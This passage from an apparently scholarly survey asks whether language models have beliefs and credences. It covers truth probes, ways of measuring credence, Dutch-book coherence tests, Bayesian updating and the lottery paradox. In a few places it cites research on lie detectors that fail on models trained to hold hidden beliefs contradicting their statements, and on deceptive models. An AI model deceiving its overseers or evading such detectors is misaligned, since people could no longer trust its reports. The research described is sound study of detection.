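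Smolin and Wilder's later results weaken the first half of this argument, because capable models accepted and declined bets for worthless points in an orderly way. But a model can apply the rules of a bet correctly without having a stake in winning.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a representation to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

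- *Accuracy*: what it marks as true is mostly true, on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: its verdicts are consistent with one another, and they cover logical combinations of statements.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it works for different subjects.
- *Use*: the model uses it, as one uses a belief, to determine what to output.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is required because true beliefs are supposed to explain a model's success. If a model answers well but the representation is only weakly related to the truth, something else must explain the good answers. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this requirement with the philosopher Donald Davidson's *principle of charity*. Someone interpreting an unknown language has to start by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, but need not assume that they are right about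 monetary policy.

The test runs a probe on settled facts that the model should have learned in training. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. They used 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as animals, cities and inventions, and always tested on a subject left out of the training. The results were fairly impressive.

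The same two philosophers had already examined this method in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023). They rebuilt it for LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, and added negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the probes' accuracy on general scientific facts.

| Layer | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training that included other negations |
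|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so lower scores suggest that the probes responded to something like an association between "earth", "orbit" and "sun", which the word "not" barely affects.

Adding more negations to the training data might fix this fault. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a more general problem would remain, because researchers can label only statements whose truth is beyond dispute. Among such statements, truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by scientists. A probe for any of these properties would pass the accuracy test, but it could fail on disputed questions, where people most want to know what a model believes.

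Herrmann and Levinstein use accuracy as a standard for belief because truth is much easier to check than reasonableness and does more to explain success. They accept that it is also defensible to require that beliefs be reasonable given the believer's evidence, since a reasonable person can be wrong. The accuracy standard causes a problem when a model has learned from falsehoods. If developers trained a model on an encyclopedia in which every capital city was wrong, an internal state that guided all the model's answers about capitals would fail a test against a real atlas. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on specially selected text.

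One partial solution is to check a probe on ordinary facts and then apply it to the unusual beliefs. *Social Priors* (2026) used 15 versions of the model Qwen3-32B, each trained to treat one "world", a set of related claims, as true and three others as false. The probe was a single direction in the activations, fitted once to the original model. It still separated true from false ordinary statements in all 15 versions, with an AUC (the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one) between 0.94 and 1.00. The study then applied the same direction to each world's claims and their negations. If the probe measures belief, negating a claim from the model's own world should lower its score, and negating a claim from a rejected world should raise it.

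A probe that works on ordinary facts may fail on implanted beliefs. *Did you lie?* tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been prompted to lie.

### Coherence

A coherent representation encodes "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" as both true or both false. If the two differed, a researcher couldn't say what the model believed. If the representation encodes degrees of belief, they should roughly obey the laws of probability. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the representation to be *rich*, so that a method that reads a model's belief in each of two statements also works on the two joined by "and".

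Testing coherence, unlike testing accuracy, does not require knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

Burns and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to build a probe without any labelled statements. They took pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and recorded the model's activations for both. Then they adjusted the probe, whose output p lies between 0 and 1, to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

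(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0 + 0.16 = 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 however uncertain the model is, so they can show at most which statement the model believes, not its credence.

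Burns and colleagues often reached over 80% accuracy, slightly better than the models' own answers. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B with simple statements and their negations, accuracy was between 50 and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one. The probe had learned to detect negation, which satisfies both terms of the formula almost perfectly. Burns and colleagues had rescaled the activations to prevent this, but it did not help here.

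A better rescaling might help, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that consistency alone still could not single out truth. A probe that chose the statement in each pair that most Westerners believe would also score close to zero on the formula. They argue that the method permits such a probe, but they did not find one.

### Uniformity

Uniformity matters in practice because researchers can train a probe only on questions whose answers they know, but they want to use it on other questions. They can test for uniformity by training a probe on one kind of statement and applying it to another.

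Herrmann and Levinstein reported weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark had found in 2023 that truth seemed to lie in different directions for statements about cities and for their negations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) showed in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that whether the directions differ depends on the layer. They trained probes at every layer of four small models on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama 3.1 8B, probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0 on the negated sentences, so they ranked nearly all the false ones above the true ones. Probes at the middle layers separated true from false sentences of both kinds.

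They trace the change to two directions, a general one that follows truth whether or not the sentence contains "not", and one that reverses when it does. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10%. They accounted for equal shares at layer 12, and the general direction accounted for more in later layers. This doesn't fully explain the 2023 failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann had probed late layers, though in an older model and with a different kind of probe.

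The evidence for uniformity is weaker outside simple facts. When the model had to do arithmetic or count how many cities in a list were in Germany, truth could be read only from later layers, and the directions for these tasks stabilized less. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction. Herrmann and Levinstein could accept that the layer varies, provided researchers had a rule for choosing it. But Poulis and colleagues found that no single layer was best for every task.

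*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the possibility that truth probes that work across many subjects respond to how likely or coherent a statement is, rather than to whether the model believes it. It also reports some evidence that these probes don't simply measure endorsement. A second probe separated claims that people of a past era believed from claims that were false even by that era's standards, and its direction was almost unrelated to the truth probe's.

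Role-play is also a hard test of uniformity. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false views, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when the probes had to separate a character's right answers from its wrong ones. A probe that followed the character's views would fail as a falsehood detector, but someone who thinks the persona holds the belief might not count that as a failure.

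### True, false or neither

The probes described so far sort every statement into true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that this and two other common assumptions are mistaken.

They first challenge the assumption that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line, which leaves no separate place for statements the model has learned nothing about. They also challenge the assumption that researchers' labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that had never encountered Bissau would have no belief about it. The third assumption they challenge is that the last token carries all the information about truth. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" doesn't become true or false until the word "Latvia", and the model may not carry that information forward to the full stop.

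They therefore built a probe that examines every token, learns which tokens carry the relevant information, and classifies statements as true, false or neither. For the third class, they wrote statements about invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested the probe on 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

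Probes with only two classes often confidently classified the statements with invented names as true or false, and they did worse on subjects they had not been trained on. The new probe did better in both respects. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the two-class probes never saw the third class in training and could reflect it only by giving uncertain results. The invented names are also an imperfect stand-in for things the model doesn't know, because a probe could learn to recognise strange words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad agree that this class needs further validation.

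Their result about directions is less open to these objections. If falsehood were simply the opposite of truth, the two directions would lie on a single line and have an effective dimension of 1. For the new probe, the effective dimension averaged 1.93, close to the maximum of 2. This is consistent with the laws of probability. A model with no idea whether a statement is true can assign a probability of 0.5 to both the statement and its negation, and still encode "no idea" separately from "false".

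### Use

A representation can be accurate, coherent and uniform without being the model's belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who predicts share prices correctly every time by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts contain information taken from the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. A probe can likewise extract accurate information from a language model that the model doesn't use. The use condition excludes such cases by requiring that the model rely on the representation.

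Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model used its internal representation of truth by asking it whether a statement was true or false and altering the activations that their probe associated with truth. If shifting those activations towards falsehood regularly makes the model answer "false" to true statements, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

Herrmann and Levinstein would also like to see the effect in other tasks. Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If someone pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should become more likely to choose the newspaper. But a model's behaviour also depends on its aims. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, though they would use the same belief to produce different sentences.

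An edit may also disturb the output in ways unrelated to truth, so the test needs a control. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave models unfinished statements such as "The city of Riga is in" and moved the activation at the last token forward and then backward along the truth direction. They measured the change in the log probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending of the same length. Suppose the forward edit raises the log probability of "Latvia" by 0.5 and the backward edit lowers it by 0.5, a difference of 1.0, while the difference for the random ending is 0.8. Then only 0.2 of the effect is specific to the correct answer, and the rest is general disturbance.

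They divided this specific effect by the residual variation in the measurements and pooled the results over 48 combinations of model and subject. The strongest edits gave 0.44 for their own probe's truth direction, 0.41 for Bürger and colleagues' direction, and 0.16 for Marks and Tegmark's simpler direction. Bürger and colleagues' direction clearly affected the output even though its probe transferred poorly to new subjects, so a representation can do well on use and badly on uniformity. Because the control was random, a direction that favoured the most familiar ending could also have passed, and using a common mistake as the control would make the test harder.

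If an edit affects the right answer no more than it affects the control, the direction has no effect specific to truth at that layer and strength. The probe may have found a by-product that the model doesn't use. But the model may also store the same information elsewhere, or have finished using it before that layer, and in either case the edit would change nothing. A null result is therefore evidence against that particular candidate, but only weak evidence against the claim that the model has beliefs.

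### Stability among other beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein worry about the stability of a model's beliefs. Stability needs its own measure, because two equally strong beliefs can differ in how easily they change. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile.

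They use the three-class probe to sort statements into those the model believes, those it disbelieves and those on which it suspends judgement. The stability of a believed proposition P is then

γ(P) = the share of other statements x, among those the model does not disbelieve, for which Pr(P | x) > t.

Here Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, which they estimate by applying a probe to the sentence "Given x, P." The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" that the probe gave to any statement it classed as believed. If there are 1,000 other statements that the model does not disbelieve, and Pr(P | x) stays above t for 880 of them, γ(P) is 0.88.

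Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The probabilities almost never satisfied the laws of coherence exactly, but adjusting them, typically by 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points depending on the subject, made them coherent.

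To test whether the measure predicts behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability. They asked the model about each belief, then had a simulated user challenge its answer three times. The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero in 24 of the 36, which weakens this evidence. The difference was also small, typically 0.01 to 0.03 per challenge in the probability of the first answer.

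The absolute scores depend heavily on the definition of "Given x, P". Dies and colleagues count it as true only if P is true and x is not false, so doubt about x can lower the score even when x is irrelevant to P. If P has a probability of 0.9 and an unrelated x has a 0.3 chance of being false, the score is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, whereas the ordinary conditional probability is still 0.9. A second method that corrects for this gave scores close to 1. The two methods ranked beliefs in broadly similar ways, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the scores. High stability is not always good, because a false belief that no evidence could change would also be highly stable.

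### A definition of belief or a guide to using the word

Herrmann and Levinstein intend their conditions to identify representations that can "fruitfully play the role of belief", not to define belief strictly. Such a representation works like a belief inside the model and is useful to the people who study it. They require uniformity mostly for the sake of this usefulness. They grant that a model that tracked the truth by a different mechanism for every subject would have beliefs in some sense. But they would not say it had a single belief-like representation, because nobody would know where to look for its view on a new subject. With better techniques, researchers might find a uniform way to read the same model without any change to the model itself.

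A representationalist like Fodor has reason to object, because whether a person believes that it is raining does not depend on the quality of brain scanners. It seems better to adopt a stricter definition, on which use and some degree of coherence are part of what belief is, while accuracy and uniformity only help researchers find it. The model trained on the false encyclopedia is a good candidate for having beliefs about capitals, and to exclude it for being wrong would be to confuse belief with something closer to knowledge.

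Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that meeting all four conditions is enough, because a state that meets them might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman called *acceptance* rather than belief. To accept a proposition is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent, reason consistently from that and let it guide everything she says, while privately thinking him guilty. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with what is at stake.

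Friedman and Duede conclude that current probes are too coarse to separate belief from acceptance, so researchers must also observe behaviour in many settings. One could combine the methods by taking probe readings while varying the evidence for a claim in some prompts and only the consequences of being wrong in others. If the reading changed with the consequences, the state would look more like acceptance than belief. Friedman and Duede warn that designing suitable data for such a test would be a research project in itself.

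## Assigning degrees of belief and checking that they cohere

A model may hold some beliefs more confidently than others, and anyone deciding whether to act on its answers needs to know which. Researchers therefore assign models credences, or degrees of belief. They need a way to measure a credence and a reason to think that the resulting number represents how strongly the model holds the belief.

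### Three ways to measure a credence

Keeling and Street describe three methods in common use, with the example of the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

- *Asking*: the researcher asks how confident the model is that Fincher directed the film. If it replies "75%", the researcher records a credence of 0.75.
- *Counting*: the researcher asks who directed the film 100 times, in separate conversations. If 95 answers name Fincher, the credence is 0.95. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is 0.4.
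- *P(True)*: the researcher inputs "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and reads off the probability that the model gives to "True" as the next token.

These methods can disagree widely. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, measured how confident OpenAI's GPT-4o was in its answers to 200 school mathematics problems, of which it got between 24% and 30% right. Its average confidence was 0.924 when the model stated a number, 0.506 when they counted repeated answers, and 0.354 when they used token probabilities, a method closely related to P(True). These three averages can't all be the model's average credence in its answers.

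Another weakness of counting is that a model can give the same answer every time and still abandon it easily. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) used 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, which gives a credence of 1 by counting. When the prompt also contained interfering material, accuracy fell to 33.8%. The paper concludes that counting captures only surface agreement. But the model's credence might have been high but unstable, like the belief that Oslo is in Norway in Dies and colleagues' example.

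### Whether the measurements track credences

Keeling and Street defend three claims about the practice of assigning credences to models. Their *semantic* claim is that scientists who do so generally mean it literally. Scientists say "the model is 75% confident" about propositions concerning films and medicine as well as about which token comes next, so the phrase is not just shorthand for a statement about token probabilities. Many of them also want more than useful numbers, since they want to train models to report their confidence honestly, which makes sense only if the models have some confidence to report.

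The *metaphysical* claim is that models plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. The best argument would be that credences explain what models can do, such as finding their way around an environment described in text, but learned patterns in language might explain the same abilities. Probes find information about truth in the activations, but Keeling and Street point out that they would also find it if a model had desires whose strength coincidentally correlated with the truth. A state that marks a proposition as true also need not record how probable the proposition is.

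The *epistemic* claim is that even if models have credences, the three methods may fail to track them.

1. A model's stated confidence comes from random sampling. A model that replies "75%" might have replied "90%" on another draw, so a single reply can't directly reveal its credence.
2. Repeating the question gives a distribution of replies, but its shape depends on settings that the user chooses. One of these is the *temperature* T. The network gives each token k a score xₖ, and the program converts the scores into probabilities by the formula pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T). Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only possible replies, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probability of "Yes" is 0.9, and at T = 2 it is about 0.63. Another common setting discards all but the likeliest tokens, which could make the reply "Yes" every time. A credence should belong to the model,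 and the model hasn't changed.
3. One can answer that the temperature used in training, usually 1, is not arbitrary, and that nothing should be discarded. Keeling and Street accept this. They object that nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should then match a credence.
4. Token probabilities avoid sampling, but they attach to tokens, whereas credences attach to propositions. Some principle has to connect the two, and Keeling and Street reject each candidate they consider.

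The third step is a stronger assumption than it may look. A person whose credence is 0.7 that Fincher directed the film would probably say "Fincher" every time if asked a hundred times who did. Choosing the most likely answer each time is a sensible policy, but the frequency of the answers then doesn't reveal the person's credence.

To see the trouble with the fourth step, suppose a model asked "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" gives a probability of 0.60 to "Yes", 0.05 to "Absolutely", 0.20 to "No", 0.12 to "Probably" and 0.03 to irrelevant tokens. Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 0.60 and leaves out "Absolutely", which means the same. Adding the two gives 0.65, but the same method gives the negation a credence of 0.20, so the two credences sum to only 0.85. Dividing 0.65 by this total gives about 0.76. This still ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition,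 and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of saying "probably" with a 60% chance of saying "yes". All these numbers can also change if the question is reworded as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?"

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend the version that Keeling and Street reject last. They define a model's credence in p as

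cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)),

where as(p) is the total probability of all replies that assent to p when the model is asked whether p, and ds(p) is the total for replies that dissent. They leave out hedges on purpose. A speaker should say "I am certain" only when her credence is high, and one can't check whether a model's hedges fit its credence if the hedges helped to define the credence. That is a good reason, though it works badly for a model trained to hedge, whose credence would then depend on the small share of replies that don't. The definition also assumes that the model answers sincerely, and it does nothing about rewording.

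Keeling and Street's first step shows that a single report is noisy, but noisy measurements can still be useful. It matters more whether the reports carry the information that guides the model's behaviour. Smolin and Wilder found that the stated probabilities of capable models predict their other answers fairly well. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. If the stated probability included everything the model had worked out about the diagnosis, the decision would tell someone who knew that probability nothing more about the true diagnosis. The decisions did carry extra information, so the models had picked up something that their stated probabilities left out, though the amount was small for the strongest models. *Do Large Language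 Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) likewise found that models' choices about which tasks to attempt were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported.

These results make it likely that a model's stated probabilities are related to whatever guides its choices. But both studies examined only outputs, so they don't establish that models have credences in Keeling and Street's sense, which are internal states that cause behaviour.

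### The laws of probability and the sure loss

Credences are supposed to obey the axioms of probability. No probability is below 0, a logical certainty has probability 1, and if two propositions exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Together these axioms imply *complementarity*, P(A) + P(not-A) = 1, and *monotonicity*, which means that a claim can't be more probable than another claim it entails. For example, the probability of rain is the probability of heavy rain plus the probability of rain that isn't heavy, so it can't be below the probability of heavy rain.

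The classic argument for obeying the axioms is that a bettor whose credences break them can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.7 to "rain" and 0.5 to "no rain", and treats its credence as a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if the proposition is true. It will pay 0.70 for the bet on rain and 0.50 for the bet on no rain, or 1.20 in total. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so the model gets back 1 and loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. If its credences had been 0.4 and 0.4, a bookmaker could have bought both bets from it for 0.80 and collected 1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*, and a bettor is exposed to one if and only if its credences break the axioms.

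*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) turns this argument into a measure of incoherence, the largest profit that a bookmaker can guarantee per unit of total stake. If the model states probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for n events, the measure is

max over b of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here bᵢ is the bookmaker's stake on event i, negative for a bet against it, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if not. In the rain example, the bookmaker does best by staking half a unit against each proposition. If it rains, the bookmaker gains −0.5 × (1 − 0.7) − 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.15 + 0.25 = 0.10. If it stays dry, the bookmaker gains 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. The measure separates serious inconsistencies from trivial ones, since credences of 0.70 and 0.32 would give only 0.01.

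The argument assumes that the bettor wants the money, values each unit of it equally, accepts either side of a bet at its stated price, and is willing to take all the bets together. Yamin and colleagues note that researchers can usually assume that people prefer more money to less, but that it is hard to justify assuming any particular preferences for a language model, and hard to offer one a believable incentive.

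The two bets may also not come from a single bettor. If the 0.7 and the 0.5 come from separate conversations, and each conversation has its own believer, then the bets are like those of two people who disagree about the weather. Together they lose 0.20, but neither is irrational. The argument applies more directly to whoever deploys the model. A company that let an agent trade its money at those prices would lose 0.20 each time, whether or not the agent cared about the loss.

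Hofweber and colleagues rely on a different argument, from the philosopher James Joyce, which doesn't involve bets and assumes only that the believer aims at accuracy. It measures inaccuracy by the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, with 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. If it rains, credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain score 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, while credences of 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. If it stays dry, the scores are 0.74 and 0.72. The second pair, which is coherent, is closer to the truth in either case. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever happens.

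### What the tests found

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as a rainy day and a cold day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

The models' errors followed the same pattern as people's. The average was near zero for sums with equal numbers of plus and minus signs. It was too high for sums with one extra plus sign, as in this example, and higher still for sums with two. The larger models deviated less, but no model was fully coherent.

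One explanation is that the model shifts every answer towards 0.5. Suppose its underlying probabilities for the three propositions are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, which are coherent, but it reports 0.8 times each probability plus 0.1. The reports are then 0.34, 0.42 and 0.66, and the sum, 0.34 + 0.42 − 0.66, is 0.10. On this account, incoherent reports come from coherent credences. Zhu and Griffiths favour a more detailed version of it. The pattern is weak evidence for this explanation, because a model that answered 0.5 to everything would produce the same pattern.

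A pull towards 0.5 can't explain failures of complementarity. If the underlying probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1, the pull raises one by as much as it lowers the other, so the reported probabilities also add up to 1. Freedman and Toni (2025) found that such failures were common in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*. They collected 517 claims whose truth is uncertain, such as the claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ, and wrote a negation, a more specific version and a more general version of each. They then asked seven models for the probability of each statement five times and averaged the answers. The table gives results for four of the models, tested on 400 claims each (100 for GPT-4o).

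| Model | Claim and negation miss a total of 100% by more than 10 points | Specific version gets a lower probability | General version gets a higher probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 62.7% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83.2% | 61.8% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.2% | 59.5% | 72.5% |
| Average of all seven | 72.1% | 58.4% | 71.8% |

Asking the models to think step by step made almost no difference to the averages. The failures of complementarity are more serious because a gap of more than ten points is too large for rounding to explain. The scores for specific and general versions are harder to interpret because giving both versions the same probability counted as a failure. Freedman and Toni chose changes that should always alter the probability, but a model that rounds to the nearest 5% could give the same number twice even if its credences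 were coherent.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Later work also measures how far a model is from coherence, instead of only whether it is coherent. The probe readings of Dies and colleagues were exactly coherent for at most 0.21% of the pairs of statements, but they typically needed a correction of only a few percentage points. The size of the correction is more informative, because noisy measurements can't be expected to be exactly coherent. A few points matter much less than the gaps that Freedman and Toni found, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different statements and tested different laws.

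### Changing credences in response to evidence

The axioms constrain credences at one time. The standard rule for changing them is *conditioning*: someone who learns E, and nothing else, should adopt as her new credence in a hypothesis H her old conditional probability

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The second equation is Bayes' theorem. Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is 0.3, and she thinks the barometer falls on 80% of days with rain and 20% of days without. Her probability that it falls today is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. If she sees it fall, her credence in rain should rise to (0.8 × 0.3)/0.38, or about 0.63. Evidence *confirms* a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, *disconfirms* it if it lowers that probability, and is *irrelevant* if it leaves the probability unchanged.

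Kim and colleagues tested for these three effects. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions on science, trivia and school mathematics, either alone or with a passage of evidence. The passage was correct, had every sentence replaced by a conflicting one, or belonged to a different question. The table gives the models' average stated confidence in their answers, with their accuracy in brackets.

| Model and questions | No passage | Correct passage | Conflicting passage | Irrelevant passage |
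|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, science | 0.925 (73%) | 0.986 (92%) | 0.875 (68%) | 0.861 (70%) |
| GPT-3.5, science | 0.851 (67%) | 0.943 (84%) | 0.827 (57%) | 0.714 (53%) |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 0.740 (8%) | 0.998 (95%) | 0.931 (2%) | 0.765 (7%) |

Correct passages raised confidence for both models on all three kinds of question, as Bayesians would predict. Conflicting passages significantly lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence but raised GPT-3.5's confidence in its mathematics answers from 0.740 to 0.931. Irrelevant passages, which should have changed nothing, mostly lowered confidence. They changed it less when they came from a different field, such as a mathematics solution attached to a science question. A passage that combined the correct sentences with contradictions of half of them raised confidence about as much as the correct passage alone.

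The methods again gave different results. When the evidence came from a better source, or was more detailed or more recent, stated confidence and confidence measured by counting both rose significantly, but confidence measured from token probabilities did not.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models follow Bayesian principles only in part. The case against the models is weaker than this suggests, because each model reported confidence in whatever answer it gave, and a misleading passage can change the answer. If GPT-3.5 adopted the wrong result from a false solution, then its confidence of 0.931 was in a different proposition from the one it had held at 0.740, and we would expect such a rise from someone who trusts the passage. The irrelevant passages also made the answers worse, so some loss of confidence was appropriate, even though a Bayesian would not have been distracted. It would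 be cleaner to name one proposition and ask the model for its probability with and without the passage.

### Whether coherence norms apply to models

Hofweber and colleagues argue that some language models are *arational* rather than irrational, meaning that no standard of rationality applies to them, just as none applies to a toaster.

They start from the idea that belief aims at truth. Someone who falsely imagines that she is the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake, but if she believes it, her belief is defective simply because it is false. They argue that the internal states of a base model aim instead at predicting the text it was trained on. This holds even if the model represents the world, since a false but simpler picture of the world would serve that aim perfectly well if it predicted the text better. Base models therefore have no beliefs in this sense, and since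 their training text is full of contradictions, there is no reason to require them to be coherent.

According to Hofweber and colleagues, training a model to be truthful changes this. Being true can then become part of the function of its internal states, which would make those states beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so the model ought to avoid them, and Joyce's argument gives it a reason to have coherent credences.

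The weak point in this argument is the inference from how a model is trained to what it aims at. Human raters reward what they believe to be true, but also what they find helpful or pleasant to read, and Hofweber and colleagues admit that this connection to truth may be too loose. An interpretationist can reach a similar conclusion without that inference. On this view, a system has credences only insofar as treating it as rational predicts its behaviour, so a system that is too incoherent has no credences and therefore can't violate a norm on them.

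Even where the norms apply, it is hard to tell whether a model is failing to meet them. A model pretrained on contradictory text and then trained for truthfulness is subject to conflicting demands, so an inconsistent answer may show only that it learned the text well. In related work, Hofweber and co-authors tried to separate these demands by training a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose degree of incoherence they controlled. The model's probabilities tracked the incoherence of the text, which they take as support for the view that the norms have some effect. When they changed the model's beliefs by editing its parameters, the result fell far short of what Bayesian updating requires.

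They don't count this last result as irrationality, because editing is done to a model from outside. They hold that norms of updating do not yet apply to language models, since a model without perception has no clear equivalent of evidence. This seems too strong, because people get much of their evidence from being told things, and a passage in a prompt looks like testimony. The error messages a coding agent reads are even closer to observations. If the believer is the virtual instance, it can receive evidence and change its credences without any change to the model's parameters.

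### Belief as credence above a threshold

The simplest account of how credence relates to outright belief is what philosophers call the *Lockean thesis*: to believe a proposition is to have a credence in it at or above some threshold, such as 0.95. Dies and colleagues based their threshold on this rule, but because their probe has three classes, their threshold can be as low as about a third, far below what most people would call belief.

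At any threshold below 1, the rule conflicts with *closure*, the requirement that whoever believes some propositions also believes what follows from them. The *lottery paradox* illustrates the conflict. Suppose that a model's threshold is 0.95 and that it knows a lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner. For each ticket, its credence that the ticket will lose is 0.99, so it believes that the ticket will lose. It follows from these 100 beliefs that every ticket will lose, but the model's credence in that is 0, since it is certain that one ticket will win.

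The failure begins at the sixth ticket. The model's credence that tickets 1 to 5 will all lose is 0.95, just enough for belief, but adding ticket 6 lowers it to 0.94. Raising the threshold to another value below 1 doesn't help, because the problem returns in a larger lottery. A threshold of 1 would restore closure, but a model that gives nearly every claim some probability of being false would then believe almost nothing.

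The same problem arises outside lotteries. If a model writes a report containing 100 independent claims and has a credence of 0.99 in each, its credence that they are all true should be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Under the threshold rule, the model believes each claim but doesn't believe that they are all true. Many philosophers find this reasonable and conclude that we should reject closure, at least for conclusions that depend on many premises.

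The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb preserves closure by adding a condition on belief. On his view, which Dies and colleagues adapted for their measure of stability, the probability of a believed proposition must stay above the threshold given any proposition that the believer doesn't disbelieve. The model doesn't disbelieve that one of the first six tickets will win, since its credence that all six will lose is only 0.94. Given that one of them will win, the probability that ticket 1 will lose is 5/6, or about 0.83, which is below the threshold. So the model doesn't believe that ticket 1 will lose, and the same reasoning applies to every other ticket. The drawback is that the model can be 99% sure of something without believing it, while believing other things it is less sure of. Dies and colleagues' graded version doesn't secure closure, because it doesn't require a belief to meet the condition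 for every proposition that the believer doesn't disbelieve.

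## Measuring calibration and what it shows

Coherent credences can still be badly wrong. For example, a model can assign a probability of 0.99 to "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and 0.01 to its negation without violating the laws of probability. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

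### Calibration error and the Brier score

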